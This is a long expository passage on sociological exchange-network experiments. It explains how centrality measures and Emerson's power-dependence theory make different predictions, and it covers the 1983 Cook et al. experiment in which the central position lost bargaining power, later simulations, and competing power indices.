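# Exchange-network experiments in which central positions lack bargaining power

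## How exchange networks, centrality and dependence are defined

An exchange network is a set of actors, such as people, firms or states, and the links along which they may make deals. A link means only that two actors are free to bargain; they may still fail to agree, or prefer somebody else. Since the 1970s sociologists, and later game theorists, have set up small exchange networks in the laboratory to find out how a person's position affects the terms they can get. The experimenter decides who may deal with whom, the participants bargain over how to divide points or money, and the researchers compare what people in different positions obtained.

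In several exchange-network experiments, including one from 1983 with five participants, the person in the middle earned no more than people at the edge. The middle person's partners had better alternatives. Most people who look at a drawing of such a network will expect the person in the middle to do best. *Centrality and power*, a chapter of Robert Hanneman's online textbook on social networks, supports that expectation. It describes actors near the middle of a line as advantaged because they lie on more of the paths between other people, while the two at the ends have no brokering power. Centrality, the number of partners and bargaining power coincide in the simplest networks but are different things, so describing the experimental results accurately requires defining each one.

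### Centrality

The usual measures of centrality go back to Freeman's *Centrality in Social Networks* (1978), which reviewed thirty years of competing proposals. Researchers all agreed that the most central position possible is the hub of a star, a network in which one actor is linked to each of the others and the others have no links among themselves. But they had based their measures on different properties of the hub, and Freeman kept three of these properties.

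Degree is the number of direct links an actor has. Freeman used it as a measure of activity because someone with many links is "in the thick of things".

Closeness measures how near an actor is to all others, with distance counted as the number of links on the shortest path. It equals the number of other actors divided by the sum of the actor's distances to them, so an actor linked directly to everyone scores 1. The measure is meant to capture independence, because an actor close to everyone needs few others to relay messages.

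An actor's betweenness is the sum, over all pairs of other people, of the fraction of shortest paths between them that pass through the actor. Freeman connected betweenness with control, because a person on the path between two others can hold back or distort what they send each other.

Suppose three people are linked in a line, C–A–B. A has two links and B and C have one each, so their degrees are 2, 1 and 1. A is one step from each of the others, which gives a distance sum of 2 and a closeness of 2/2 = 1. B is one step from A and two from C, which gives a sum of 3 and a closeness of 2/3, and C has the same values. The only path between B and C runs through A, so A has a betweenness of 1 and B and C have 0. The same arithmetic gives the values that Freeman tabulated for a five-point chain.

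| Network | Position | Degree | Sum of distances | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Line of three | End | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Line of five | Middle | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Line of five | Next to the middle | 2 | 7 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Line of five | End | 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0 |

On the longer line, the middle person and the two neighbours have the same degree, but the middle person still has the highest closeness and betweenness. None of the measures therefore ranks the middle person below the neighbours.

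Freeman had communication in mind when he defined these measures. The research tradition behind them began in the late 1940s at Alex Bavelas's laboratory at MIT, where the first studies linked centrality to how efficiently groups solved problems and to whom their members saw as the leader. A message can travel from B through A to C, so it makes sense to measure who is on the route. A deal between A and B usually passes nothing on to C, so A has nothing to hold up. Betweenness is therefore a reason to expect control only if something flows through the middle position, as when A buys from B in order to sell to C. Freeman held that the choice of measure should depend on the application, and that measures should ideally come from an explicit model of the process under study.

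### Power as the other side's dependence

Most of the early experimenters started from an older model of bargaining, set out in *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962). Emerson argued that power belongs to the relation between two actors, not to a person. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so saying that X has power is empty until one adds over whom. He was objecting to the practice among sociologists of the time of ranking the members of a community from most to least powerful and calling the ranking a power structure.

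He derived it from dependence, that is, from how much an actor needs a partner. The dependence of A on B rises with the value A places on what B can provide, and it falls with the availability of the same thing elsewhere. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that the two are equal:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

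power of B over A = dependence of A on B

One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. The builder depends more on a lender if he wants the house more, and less if he can more easily borrow elsewhere. Emerson saw that this closely resembles supply and demand, but he preferred to speak of dependence because the same reasoning could then cover friends, parents and children, or nations bound by a treaty.

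Emerson left open exactly how value and availability combine, calling it an empirical question. His equations therefore imply that a borrower with fewer lenders is weaker, but not how much worse the terms of the loan will be. Much of the later dispute among exchange theorists is about how to quantify such effects.

Power in this sense is also a potential, which shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. Bargaining power is the potential to obtain favourable terms at a partner's expense, and power use is the share of a deal that an actor actually obtains. The experiments measure power use and infer bargaining power from it. An equal split might mean that neither side had an advantage, or that one side had an advantage and did not use it.

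Emerson used children at play to illustrate how a network affects the relation between two people. A and B are each other's only playmates and equally keen to play, so they depend on each other equally and will probably take turns deciding what to do. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now has somebody else to play with, so A depends less on B, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate and that B would agree to A's proposals more often, even if none of the children understood why. The balance between A and B has shifted because of A's link to C, whom B may never have met.

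This is the line C–A–B again, and the most central child, A, is also the most powerful. Centrality and power can differ only in networks with more than three members.

### Why a count of partners can mislead

Emerson did not expect such an imbalance to last. The weaker child might lose interest in playing, raise A's interest by flattering A with status, or join forces with C so that A had to deal with them as a unit. B and C might also each look for new friends. If B befriends E and C befriends D, the network becomes the line D–C–A–B–E. Emerson remarked that a longer line balances some of its relations but not the network as a whole, and he did not specify which relations.

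A is still in the exact middle and still has two playmates, but A's bargaining position is weaker. Suppose each pair that makes a deal divides 10 points, and each person can make at most one deal per round. (The numbers are only for illustration.) On the short line, B and C had nobody but A. Either would rather take 3 points than get nothing, so A could keep 7. On the long line, E has nobody but B, so B can get 7 from E for the same reason. To make a deal with B, A has to offer at least 7, which leaves A with at most 3. Turning to C doesn't help, because C can get the same from D.

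A's degree is 2 in both networks, but A's partners need a deal with A in the short network and can do well without one in the long network. A partner who has better offers is either effectively unavailable to A or available only on terms that leave A little of the gain. Emerson's definition allows for this, since he wrote that any assessment of dependence must include the costs of an alternative. A count of links leaves those costs out. Assessing A's alternatives requires looking at the alternatives of A's partners, and then at those of the partners' partners, since what B can demand from A depends on how badly off E is.

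The argument assumes that E fears being left out and so accepts a smaller share. If E held out for an equal split, B would have only 5 points to fall back on and A could keep up to 5. Only an experiment can show how far real people push such an advantage.

A count of partners can also mislead when some deals are worth more than others. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel's 2016 review of the laboratory work, *Social Exchange Networks*, describes a 1978 experiment by Karen Cook and Emerson in which everyone had the same number of possible partners. In one version, deals with one particular person were worth more than deals among the rest, and that person gained a lasting advantage in earnings. In the other version, all deals had the same value, and the differences in earnings shrank to a very low level. Availability, measured as the number of possible partners, was equal in both versions, so the lasting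 advantage must have come from value, the other half of Emerson's definition of dependence.

### How one deal affects another

The example with 10 points also relied on the rule that each person makes one deal per round. Without it, B could make deals with both A and E, and they would no longer compete. Emerson introduced terms for this in 1972, and Cook and colleagues gave the clearest version of them in their 1983 experiment.

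Two of an actor's links are negatively connected if a deal on one rules out a deal on the other. For example, someone with one used car to sell and two interested buyers can sell to only one of them.

Two links are positively connected if a deal on one depends on a deal on the other. For example, a couple who must sell their flat to pay for a house have two such links, one to the owner of the house and one to the buyer of the flat.

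Two links are independent if a deal on one neither requires nor rules out a deal on the other. A piano teacher with plenty of free hours can take on a new pupil whatever the other pupils decide. If the teacher has only one free hour and two people want it, the links to those two are negatively connected, although a drawing of the network would look the same.

Even with three people, power depends on how the links are connected as well as on who is linked to whom. On the line C–A–B, A has a degree of 2, a closeness of 1 and a betweenness of 1 under any of these rules. With negative connections, C can stand in for B, which reduces A's dependence on B. With independent links, C does not affect the talks between A and B, and if those talks break down, A loses only that deal. With positive connections, C cannot stand in for B. If A cannot make the deal with C without B, A loses both deals when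 talks with B break down, so the link to C makes A more dependent on B.

The meaning of "positive" varies in the literature. Neuhofer and colleagues describe positively connected networks, which they also call inclusionary, as those in which exchange in one relation is independent of exchange in another, so people may deal with several partners in a round. Cook and colleagues (1983) would call those links independent and use "positive connection" for something else. The definition affects the expected result, because a failed negotiation poses little risk to the person in the middle under the first meaning but considerable risk under the second.

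Patton and Willer (1990), in *Connection and power in centralized exchange networks*, used a rival vocabulary. They sorted connections into exclusion, inclusion and null, and presented inclusion as a type that earlier work had not recognised. Corra (2008), in *Inclusion and ordering*, defines a position as inclusively connected when it must exchange with two or more others to benefit from any one of them. For example, a concert promoter needs both a hall and a band, because either contract is useless without the other. Exclusion corresponds to negative connection and null to independent links, while inclusion is a strict form of positive connection in the 1983 sense. The 2016 review uses "inclusionary" to mean something different.

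### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments follow a design that Neuhofer and colleagues trace to a 1983 study by Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to positions in a network, and they keep those positions throughout. In each round, people who share a link may negotiate over how to divide a fixed number of points, exchanging offers and counter-offers until they reach a binding agreement or time runs out. In the usual version, called negatively connected, each person may complete only one deal per round, and two people who fail to agree get nothing from each other.

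These rules fit Emerson's theory fairly closely. Because participants are assigned to positions at random, lasting differences between positions are unlikely to come from the people in them. Every link carries the same sum, so value is equal everywhere and only availability can differ. A failed negotiation pays nothing, so a participant's outside option, the best that person could obtain if the present negotiation failed, has to come from another link in the network. The limit of one deal makes those other links real alternatives. It also creates the possibility of exclusion, which is ending a round without a deal because all possible partners have dealt with others. Repetition gives people time to discover their position. Someone who got no deal in one round can offer more in the next, and someone who always gets a deal can begin to ask for more, even if neither has seen a map of the network.

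Experiments differ in whether participants know the shape of the network, their own place in it, or what others earn. The 1983 study restricted this information because people who can see that a partner is earning much less than they are may settle for a fairer split, which would hide the effect of position. Many later experiments told participants the sum at stake, the shape of the network and their position in it. When two studies of the same network report different splits, what participants knew is one of the first things to check.

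Figures for bargaining power can refer to deals or to rounds. Someone who gets 4 points out of 10 in every deal but completes a deal in only half the rounds averages 2 points a round. That position looks mildly weak when measured by its share per deal, but much weaker when measured by average earnings, which also count the rounds in which it was excluded. Power use as a share of completed deals leaves those rounds out.

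## The 1983 five-person experiment in which the centre lost

The earliest experiments in this tradition could not separate centrality from dependence, because both predicted the same winner. In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), Cook and Emerson made deals with one member of a four-person group worth more than the other deals, and that person gained a lasting advantage. The more valuable links form a star with that person at the hub.

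Freeman's measures all rank the hub of a star first. Emerson's theory does too, since the hub could get a valuable deal from any of three people, who could each get one only from the hub. A win for the hub therefore supports both equally. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, reanalysed the networks that Cook's group had studied and left out the four-person star as uninteresting, because its hub is the most central person under any definition.

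Two findings from the 1978 experiment mattered for the next one. First, position affected how people behaved even when they did not know which position they held or how much power it gave them. Researchers could therefore withhold the map of the network without losing the effect. Second, people in strong positions held back from using their power. Concern for fairness restrained them, as did attachment to particular partners, which Cook and Emerson called commitment. (Where power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men.) Researchers who wanted to see the effect of position clearly therefore had a reason to hide what partners earned.

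### A network that separates the two predictions

Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi reported the next experiment in 1983, in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks*. They used a five-person network in which the two approaches disagree. Four links worth 24 points each join the five people in a line:

F – E – D – E – F

A fifth link, worth only 8 points, joins the two Fs. The letters stand for types of position, so the two Es are in the same situation, and so are the two Fs. Each person may close only one deal per round, so all of a person's links are negatively connected.

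Centrality predicts that D will do best, then the Es, then the Fs. On the line of 24-point links, D has the highest closeness and betweenness, and the same degree as the Es.

If bargaining power comes from dependence, the Es should do best and D should do no better than the Fs. An F who can't agree with the neighbouring E can get only a share of 8 points elsewhere, so each E can get good terms from an F. D is then as badly placed as the middle child on Emerson's longer line, because both of D's partners can do well without D.

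The most important comparison is therefore how D and E divide the 24 points. D should get more than 12 if a central position gives bargaining power, while E should get more than 12 if dependence determines bargaining power.

### How the middle person loses

Five people who can close one deal each can close at most two deals worth 24 points, so in every round somebody goes without one. There are three ways to arrange two such deals:

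- Both Es deal with the neighbouring Fs, and D gets nothing.
- D deals with the E on the left, the E on the right deals with the neighbouring F, and the F on the left gets nothing.
- D deals with the E on the right, the E on the left deals with the neighbouring F, and the F on the right gets nothing.

Both Es have a deal in all three cases. D and the two Fs are in effect three people competing for two partners.

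Suppose everybody begins by splitting evenly and both Es deal with the Fs in the first round. (The bids here are only illustrative.) D earns nothing, so in the second round D offers the E on the left 13 points. That E accepts, leaving the F on the left with nothing. The other F is getting 12 points from an E and has no reason to give that up for a share of the 8 points the two Fs could divide, so the F on the left can only outbid D by offering the E, say, 14. D then has to offer 15 or try the E on the right, in which case the F on that side misses out and starts bidding too.

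Having a second partner does not help D. If D makes a deal with either E, the F next to that E goes without a good deal and so will bid against D in the next round. The Es don't have to bid against each other for D in the same way, because each has an F to deal with if D goes elsewhere. An E can accept the better of two offers and, after a few rounds without failing to make a deal, can start to ask for more.

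None of this requires the actors to understand the network. In *Exchange Networks* (Bonacich 2011), an interactive simulation that cites the 1983 paper, actors who went without a deal in one round offer more in the next, and actors who made a deal offer less. Under this simple rule, the Es, who nearly always make a deal, keep cutting their offers, while D and the Fs raise theirs again each time they miss out.

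The 8-point link limits this process. If both Fs are getting less than 4 points from the Es, they would do better to split the 8 points evenly with each other. An E therefore can't hold the Fs below 4 points for long, which leaves the E with at most about 20. D has no 8-point deal to fall back on, but D only has to match what an F would offer, so an E should get about 20 from D as well. Terms would not settle completely, because in each round one of the three competitors gets nothing and has a reason to bid slightly more. But if the bidding pushes the Fs below 4 points, the 8-point deal becomes attractive again and an E risks missing out. If everyone cares only about points, an E's share should therefore hover around 20.

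The argument, like the earlier 10-point example, depends on the limit of one deal per round, so the prediction changes in networks where one deal requires or permits another.

### The experiment and its results

Cook and colleagues recruited 100 students and divided them into 20 groups of five. Each group bargained for 27 rounds of up to 180 seconds each. Some groups received high pay for their points and the others low pay. Participants knew nothing about the network beyond their own links.

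Because of that restriction, Es could not have done better than Ds by knowing that their position was better. D and each E had two possible partners and could divide 24 points with either, so their own links put them in identical situations. If Es nevertheless did better, the reason must lie further away in the network, in what their partners could get from other people.

In the final block of rounds the Es took more than half in both kinds of deal:

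| Groups | Points E took from D (of 24) | Points E took from F (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.26 | 16.18 |
| High pay | 17.19 | 16.91 |
| Low pay | 13.32 | 15.45 |

(The last figure follows from the others on the assumption that half of the groups were in each pay condition, which the three figures for D bear out.)

D, the person in the middle, thus kept fewer than 9 of the 24 points on average, and fewer than 7 when points were worth more money. The prediction based on centrality was more than 12. D did hardly better than the Fs at the ends of the line, who kept about 8 points.

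The advantage built up over time. Bonacich took lower figures from the same paper, 13.97 points from D and 15.43 from F, which makes sense if they are averages that include the earlier rounds. We would expect a growing advantage if Es learn from experience that they can ask for more, and Ds and Fs learn that they have to offer more. An experiment with fewer rounds would therefore have found a smaller effect, and 27 rounds may not have been enough to see all of it.

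### Why pay for points changed the outcome

The network and everyone's alternatives were the same in both pay conditions, so in Emerson's terms the Es had the same bargaining power in both, but they differed in power use. An even split is 12 points and the theoretical limit is 20, so an E can gain about 8 points from a strong position. By the end, the Es in the high-pay groups had gained about two-thirds of that in deals with D, and the Es in the low-pay groups had gained about a sixth.

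A plausible reason is that pressing an advantage takes effort. An E has to reject an acceptable offer, wait for a better one and perhaps disappoint a partner, and many people won't bother for a small payment. A D, in the weaker position, who loses little by missing a round also has less reason to raise an offer. The experiment varied the pay of everyone in a group together, so it cannot show which effect mattered more.

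Pay affected deals between E and D much more than deals between E and F. The gap between the conditions is almost 4 points for D and about 1.5 for F. One possible explanation is that an F could see from the start that the position was weak, because an F has one good link and one poor one and must agree with a single person to earn much. A D has two good links and would notice the problem only after some failures. Es may also have to play two partners off against each other more actively to get good terms from D. But with so few groups in each condition, the difference might not appear in another sample.

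The low-pay result makes the experiment less decisive than the overall averages suggest. The 13.32 points that Es took from D in those groups were not significantly more than half, so E may have had no real advantage over D. The result still doesn't support centrality, which predicted that D would take more than half. Only the high-pay groups show that the middle position was a clear disadvantage.

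If Cook and colleagues had run only the low-pay groups, they might have concluded that E and D had about equal power. Measured power use is a lower bound on what a position could yield, because someone who tried harder might get more from it.

### Simulations of larger networks

Filling larger networks with paid participants is expensive, so Cook and colleagues simulated networks of 7, 10 and 13 actors and reran the five-person network the same way. In all four networks, D is in the centre and linked only to Es, and each E is also linked to one or more Fs at the edge. The larger networks each have three Es, with three Fs in the network of 7, six in the network of 10 and nine in the network of 13. Fs are also linked to each other, and these links are worth 8 points.

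Bonacich collected the mean points per deal that E obtained in each simulation:

| Actors | Es | D and Fs together | E's points from D | E's points from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 | 3 | 10 | 19.34 | 20.00 |

D is the most central actor in all four networks by every conventional measure that includes indirect links, but E took well over half of the points from D in each one.

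E's advantage grows with the number of actors competing for each E. E did least well in the network of 7, where four actors compete for three Es and only one has to go without a 24-point deal. E did a little better in the network of 5, where three actors compete for two Es. With ten competitors for three Es, the average E took the full 20 points from an F. The total number of actors cannot explain this pattern, since E did worse in the network of 7 than in the network of 5.

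The network of 7 is the most instructive of the four because the advantage shifted from D to E during the simulation. D has three partners and each E has two. At first D was ahead, and E took 10.56 of the 24 points in a deal between them. By the end E was taking 18.47.

The likely explanation is that having more partners helps only until those partners discover what they can get elsewhere. Early offers barely reflect who is scarce. While everyone is still asking for roughly half, D, with three partners, has three chances of receiving a good offer and can choose the best. But each of those partners, the Es, also has an F who needs a deal. When D deals with an E, that E's F goes without and offers more in the next round. As the Fs' offers rise, the Es come to expect those terms, and D has to match them with all three partners.

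The opening rounds alone would make the central actor look strong. The average across deals, 15.21 points for E, also hides the reversal, because it combines rounds in which D was ahead with rounds in which D was far behind.

### Why people stopped short of the limit

The simulated actors came near the limit of 20 points, but the students fell short of it, with Es ending about 3 points below even in the high-pay groups. The simulated actors were maximisers that always took the better offer and adjusted their demands to what had happened, however lopsided the terms had become.

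The 1978 experiment had already identified two other things people care about, fairness and commitment. The 1983 design weakened the influence of fairness by restricting information, but it could not weaken commitment in the same way. Participants kept their positions throughout, so they met the same few partners in every round. An E who has dealt with D several times may prefer to continue doing so even though an F offers a point more, in which case the F's higher offer no longer puts pressure on D.

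Because pay was low, the students gave up little money by acting on such preferences, and they had only 27 rounds to discover what they could demand. The experiment varied only the pay, so it is hard to say how much each of these factors contributed. The simulations show that the structure of the network and a simple desire for points are enough to make the centre lose. The psychological factors identified in 1978 make this effect smaller.

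The simulation's agreement with the experiment is limited evidence, however, because the researchers chose the rules that the simulated actors followed. If actors raise their offers after being excluded and lower them after succeeding, anyone who is rarely excluded will gain an advantage. The simulations of larger networks show what follows from those rules, but further experiments were needed to test whether students in a 13-person network would behave the same way.

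### The authors' own measure: removing a position

Emerson had defined dependence for a pair of people, but Cook and colleagues wanted a way to rank all the positions in a network at once. In a passage that Bonacich quotes, they complained that the concepts of power and dependence were "too closely bound to dyadic analysis". They credited centrality with taking the whole structure into account, even though it ranked these positions wrongly.

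Their solution was to ask how much the network as a whole depends on a position. One works out the largest total number of points that the group could earn in a round, then removes the position together with its links, and works out the largest total again. The fall in the total is the measure. For the five-person network the calculation is short:

| Position removed | Best deals among those who remain | Largest total |
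|---|---|---|
| None | Two deals worth 24 | 48 |
| D | Each E with the neighbouring F | 48 |
| One F | D with the E who has lost a partner, and the other E with the other F | 48 |
| One E | D with the other E, and the two Fs with each other | 32 |

Removing an E lowers the total the group can earn by 16 points. Removing D or an F doesn't lower it, because the other four people can pair off without D, and D can take the place of a missing F. The measure therefore ranks the Es first and D and the Fs equal, as Cook and colleagues predicted.

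The calculation shows why D's central place is worth so little. If D threatened to leave, the Es could deal with the Fs and lose nothing. If an E left, the group's total would fall from 48 points to 32, so the other four could let that E keep up to 16 points in a round and still have at least as much between them as they would without the E.

The measure predicts the direction of the simulated results equally well. If one counts only the 24-point links, the largest total in the networks of 7, 10 and 13 is 72 points. Removing an E lowers it to 48 in all three, while removing D or an F leaves it unchanged. The measure therefore correctly ranks E above D in the network of 7, even though D has more partners there.

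The measure is less accurate in predicting the size of the advantage. By this count, the fall is 24 points in all three of the larger networks, but E's average take from an F rose from 16.97 to 20.00 as the number of Fs increased. The measure depends on whether anyone can replace a missing actor, not on how many replacements are available. With one spare partner, two people who take turns missing out may take a long time to bid each other down, whereas with seven spare partners, most of them miss out in every round.

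Another weakness is that a fall in the group's total is only indirectly related to how two people will divide 24 points. The measure also depends on people finding the arrangement with the highest total, but D might deal with an E while the two Fs deal with each other, which earns the group only 32 points. In 1988 a rival research group criticised the measure and proposed a different index, calculated from the paths in the network.

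### Centrality with the sign reversed

Bonacich offered a different repair. He kept the idea that a person's standing depends on the standing of that person's partners, but allowed the effect to be negative. His formula is

c(i) = sum over the partners j of i of [α + β × c(j)]

where c(i) is the score of person i. The number α only sets the scale. With β equal to zero, the score is proportional to the number of partners. With a positive β, partners with high scores raise a person's own score, which suits a communication network in which well-informed contacts are useful. With a negative β, partners with high scores lower it. Bonacich argued that this suits bargaining, where it helps to have partners who have few options.

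Applied to the 24-point links of the five-person network with α set to 1, the formula gives these scores:

| β | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 6.92 | 6.15 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.4 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

D ranks first when β is positive, as in ordinary centrality, but the Es rank first when β is negative. Each F is weak because it has only one partner. The Es are strong because each has a weak partner, and D is weak because both of its partners are strong. Bonacich linked the sign of β to whether the links are positively or negatively connected, so a researcher can choose the sign from the rules of the exchange before seeing the results.

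In the network of 7, this approach puts D first, although D ended far behind in the simulation. D has three partners, each E has two and each F has one, and the scores stay in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 whatever β is. Each actor's partners have, in total, exactly twice as many links as the actor does (six for D, four for an E and two for an F), so looking further out adds no information and the formula only reproduces the number of partners.

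Bonacich dealt with this by counting each F as a partner of an E, but not the E as a partner of the F. This gives the Fs a score of zero and, if β is negative enough, puts E first. At β = −0.4, E scores 1.40 and D 1.05, but at β = −0.3, D is still ahead, with 1.41 against 1.29. He called the change ad hoc, and someone who did not already know the result would have had no reason to treat the Fs' links differently or to prefer −0.4 to −0.3. The removal measure gets this case right without adjustment because it is based on whether the others could manage without D, which can't be determined from the number of links around D.

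Bonacich's measure does have one advantage over the removal measure. Cook and colleagues predicted that D and F would be equally weak against E. On average, E took less from D than from F in the experiment and in all four simulations, which suggests that D was slightly stronger than F. With a negative β, Bonacich's formula gives D a higher score than F in the five-person network, and Bonacich counted this in its favour.

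The final-block figures weaken that point. In the high-pay groups E took 17.19 points from D and 16.91 from F, so D did slightly worse than F. The differences in either direction are small. D may begin with an advantage over F, because it has two good links and F has one, and lose most of it as the bidding goes on, which would fit both sets of figures. In that case D and F could reasonably be described as ending up equal, even if averages over many rounds favour D.

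### What the results leave open

All the experimental and simulated results so far are in points per completed deal, so they exclude rounds in which a position earned nothing.

This is not a serious concern for the comparison between D and E. In the final block of the high-pay groups, D kept about 6.8 points per deal and an E about 17. Even if D made a deal in every round, an E would have had to miss roughly 60 per cent of the rounds to earn as little as D, which is hard to imagine when two people are bidding for each E. The frequency of deals could matter a lot, however, for the comparison between D and F, who got nearly the same terms in each deal. If D made a deal in every round, one of the two Fs would have to miss out each time, so D would earn about 6.8 points per round and an F only about half that on average. If the Es preferred to deal with the Fs, D would earn almost nothing.

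The experiment also has fewer independent observations than rounds. Twenty groups played 27 rounds each, 540 in total, but a generous E or a stubborn D affects every deal in a group, and a split that five people have settled into tends to continue. It is safer to treat the experiment as 20 observations, with about ten in each pay condition. That is enough to establish a gap of 5 points in the high-pay groups, since all the groups faced the same incentives and the direction agrees with the simulations. Differences of a point or less, such as the one between D and F, are too small to support much interpretation.

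Whether D was the most central person in the network depends on whether the 8-point link counts. Cook and colleagues left it out when they calculated centrality, and Bonacich followed them, which makes the network a line with D in the middle. Including the link turns the line into a ring. All five people then have two partners, the same distance to the others and the same number of shortest paths passing through them, so their degree, closeness and betweenness are equal. Someone who counts every permitted deal as a link could therefore argue that the experiment had no central person.

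There are good reasons to reject that conclusion. Counting an 8-point link the same as a 24-point link discards information about value that any theory of exchange needs. The 8-point link can also be included at its proper weight, using an older centrality measure that Bonacich proposed in 1972. This measure makes each person's score proportional to the sum of their partners' scores, weighted by the strength of the links. With strengths of 24 and 8 in the ring, D scores 1.11 for every 1.00 that an E scores, and an F scores 0.68. D is still the most central and the order is the same as on the line, although D's lead over the Es is modest.

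The 8-point link cannot be why D lost, either. It gives the Fs an alternative to the Es, which limits how much an F will offer and how much D has to offer to match. Without it, each F could trade only with the neighbouring E, and D and the two Fs could bid each other down almost to zero if they cared only about points.

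## The 1988 test of who can be shut out of a deal

The removal measure ranked the positions in the 1983 network correctly, but David Willer, who was developing a rival theory of exchange, published an objection to it in 1986. Cook, Gillmore and Yamagishi (1986) replied the same year in *Point and Line Vulnerability as Bases for Predicting the Distribution of Power*. In graph theory, a point is a position and a line is a link, so a network's vulnerability can be tested by removing a person or by removing a single link while leaving both people in place.

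The two tests give different results in the 1983 network. Removing an E lowers the group's total by 16 points a round, but removing any one link doesn't lower it, because the five people can still make two 24-point deals without it. An E is strong because it has two partners, and neither link is essential by itself.

Both tests measure what the group would lose, which isn't the same as what one person can threaten another with. Sheldon (2015), in *Network Exchange Theory*, gives a five-person example that brings out the difference. Q has links to P, R and S, and S also has a link to T:

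P – Q – S – T, with R attached to Q

If everyone chose one best friend, Q could leave out either P or R, but not S, who could choose T instead.

Now suppose each link carries 24 points and each person can make one deal. The group can earn at most 48 points, with Q dealing with P or R and S dealing with T. If Q, S or T leaves, the group can make only one deal and the total falls by 24, but if P or R leaves, the total stays the same. The removal measure therefore gives T the same score as Q, even though T has no alternative to S, while P and R must compete for a deal with Q. T affects the total only because, without T, S also has to compete for a deal with Q.

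Markovsky, Willer and Patton (1988), in *Power Relations in Exchange Networks*, instead explained power by exclusion. They counted paths to determine who could leave whom without a deal.

### Counting paths by length

A path is a chain of links that visits nobody twice, and its length is the number of links in it. For each length, one counts how many paths lead away from a position without sharing anyone except the person at the start. The index adds the counts for odd lengths and subtracts those for even lengths:

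index = (paths of length 1) − (paths of length 2) + (paths of length 3) − (paths of length 4) + …

A path of length 1 helps because it leads to a possible partner. A path of length 2 hurts because it leads to someone else that partner could deal with. A path of length 3 helps because it leads to someone who might deal with that rival instead. Centrality Zoo's *Graph theoretic power index* gives the general rule that odd paths either provide an alternative directly or reduce the effect of a harmful path.

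On the line of five, F – E – D – E – F, each E has two partners, an F and D. D can deal with the other E instead, and that E can deal with its own F instead of D, so each E scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. D also has two partners, but each of them can deal with an F instead, so D scores 2 − 2 = 0.

| Network | Position | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with three spokes | Hub | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
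| Star with three spokes | Spoke | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line of four | Inner | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Line of four | End | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Line of five | D (middle) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line of five | E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Line of five | F (end) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each spoke of the star has two rivals, but the paths to both run through the hub, so the ban on overlap makes them count as one. Without the ban, each added spoke would push every spoke's score further below zero, even though one rival is enough to let the hub refuse any spoke.

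On a line, the calculation simplifies to adding 1 for each side of a position that contains an odd number of people and 0 for each side that contains an even number. This works because an even group can pair off by itself, while an odd group leaves one person over who needs the person in that position. An E has one person on one side and three on the other, so both sides need the E. D has two people on each side, so neither side needs D.

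The middle person of a line of three has one person on each side and scores 2. On a line of seven, the middle person has three on each side and scores 2 again, while on a line of nine the score drops back to 0. Adding one person at each end is therefore enough to turn a strong centre into a weak one, or a weak centre into a strong one. On lines with an even number of people, everybody has one odd side and one even side, so all the scores are 1 and the index predicts no strong positions at all. (People in the line of four do not in fact earn equal amounts, but the differences are moderate.)

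The index also works for the simulated network of seven, where Bonacich's formula ranked D first. With only the 24-point links counted, E scores 2 and D scores 0, the same as on the line of five. In the networks of 10 and 13, where each E has more Fs, E's score rises to 3 and then 4, while D and the Fs stay at 0. In the simulations, the Es also took more from the Fs in each larger network, a pattern the removal measure did not capture.

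That match is suggestive, but the 1988 theory used only the existence and direction of a gap, not its size. The count also treats every link alike. Including the 8-point link between the Fs would turn the 1983 network into a ring in which everybody scores 2 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the index would predict no advantage for anyone. The index therefore suits networks where all the deals are worth about the same.

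### Whom people approach and when they agree

A score has no effect on a deal until people act on it. Lovaglia, Skvoretz, Markovsky and Willer (1996), in *Automated Theoretical Analysis of Exchange Networks*, set out the assumptions that connected the two in the 1988 theory:

- People approach partners with a lower index than their own. Somebody who has no such partner approaches the weakest partner available.
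- Two people can make a deal only if each approaches the other. If they don't, one treats their link as broken.
- If the broken links split the network into pieces, one calculates the index afresh for each piece.
- If two partners' scores still differ, the one with the higher score has a strong advantage.

No ties break in the line of five. The Es approach D and the Fs, who score lower, and D and the Fs approach the Es because they have no other possible partners.

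Sheldon's network does break. Q scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the other four score 1 each. S can approach Q or T and chooses T, who has the lower score. The link between Q and S drops out, which leaves a line of three, P – Q – R, and a separate pair, S and T. Q now scores 2, P and R score 0, and S and T score 1 each. The theory predicts that Q will take most of the points in a deal with P or R, while S and T will divide theirs evenly, which agrees with the reasoning about best friends.

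Comparing offers gives the same result. S can expect 12 points from T and would want at least as much from Q, but Q can get far more than 12 from P or R. Neither Q nor S gains from dealing with the other, so their link doesn't affect the bargaining. The link still makes S more central than T, since S has more links and lies on every path between T and the other three people. But the theory gives S no advantage over T, because Q would offer S worse terms than T does.

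### A network that the procedure could not classify

In 1995, the sociologist Noah Friedkin noticed a five-person network on which the 1988 paper's procedure failed. X and Y are linked to each other. Two others, both called W, are linked to X and to Y. The fifth, V, is linked only to X.

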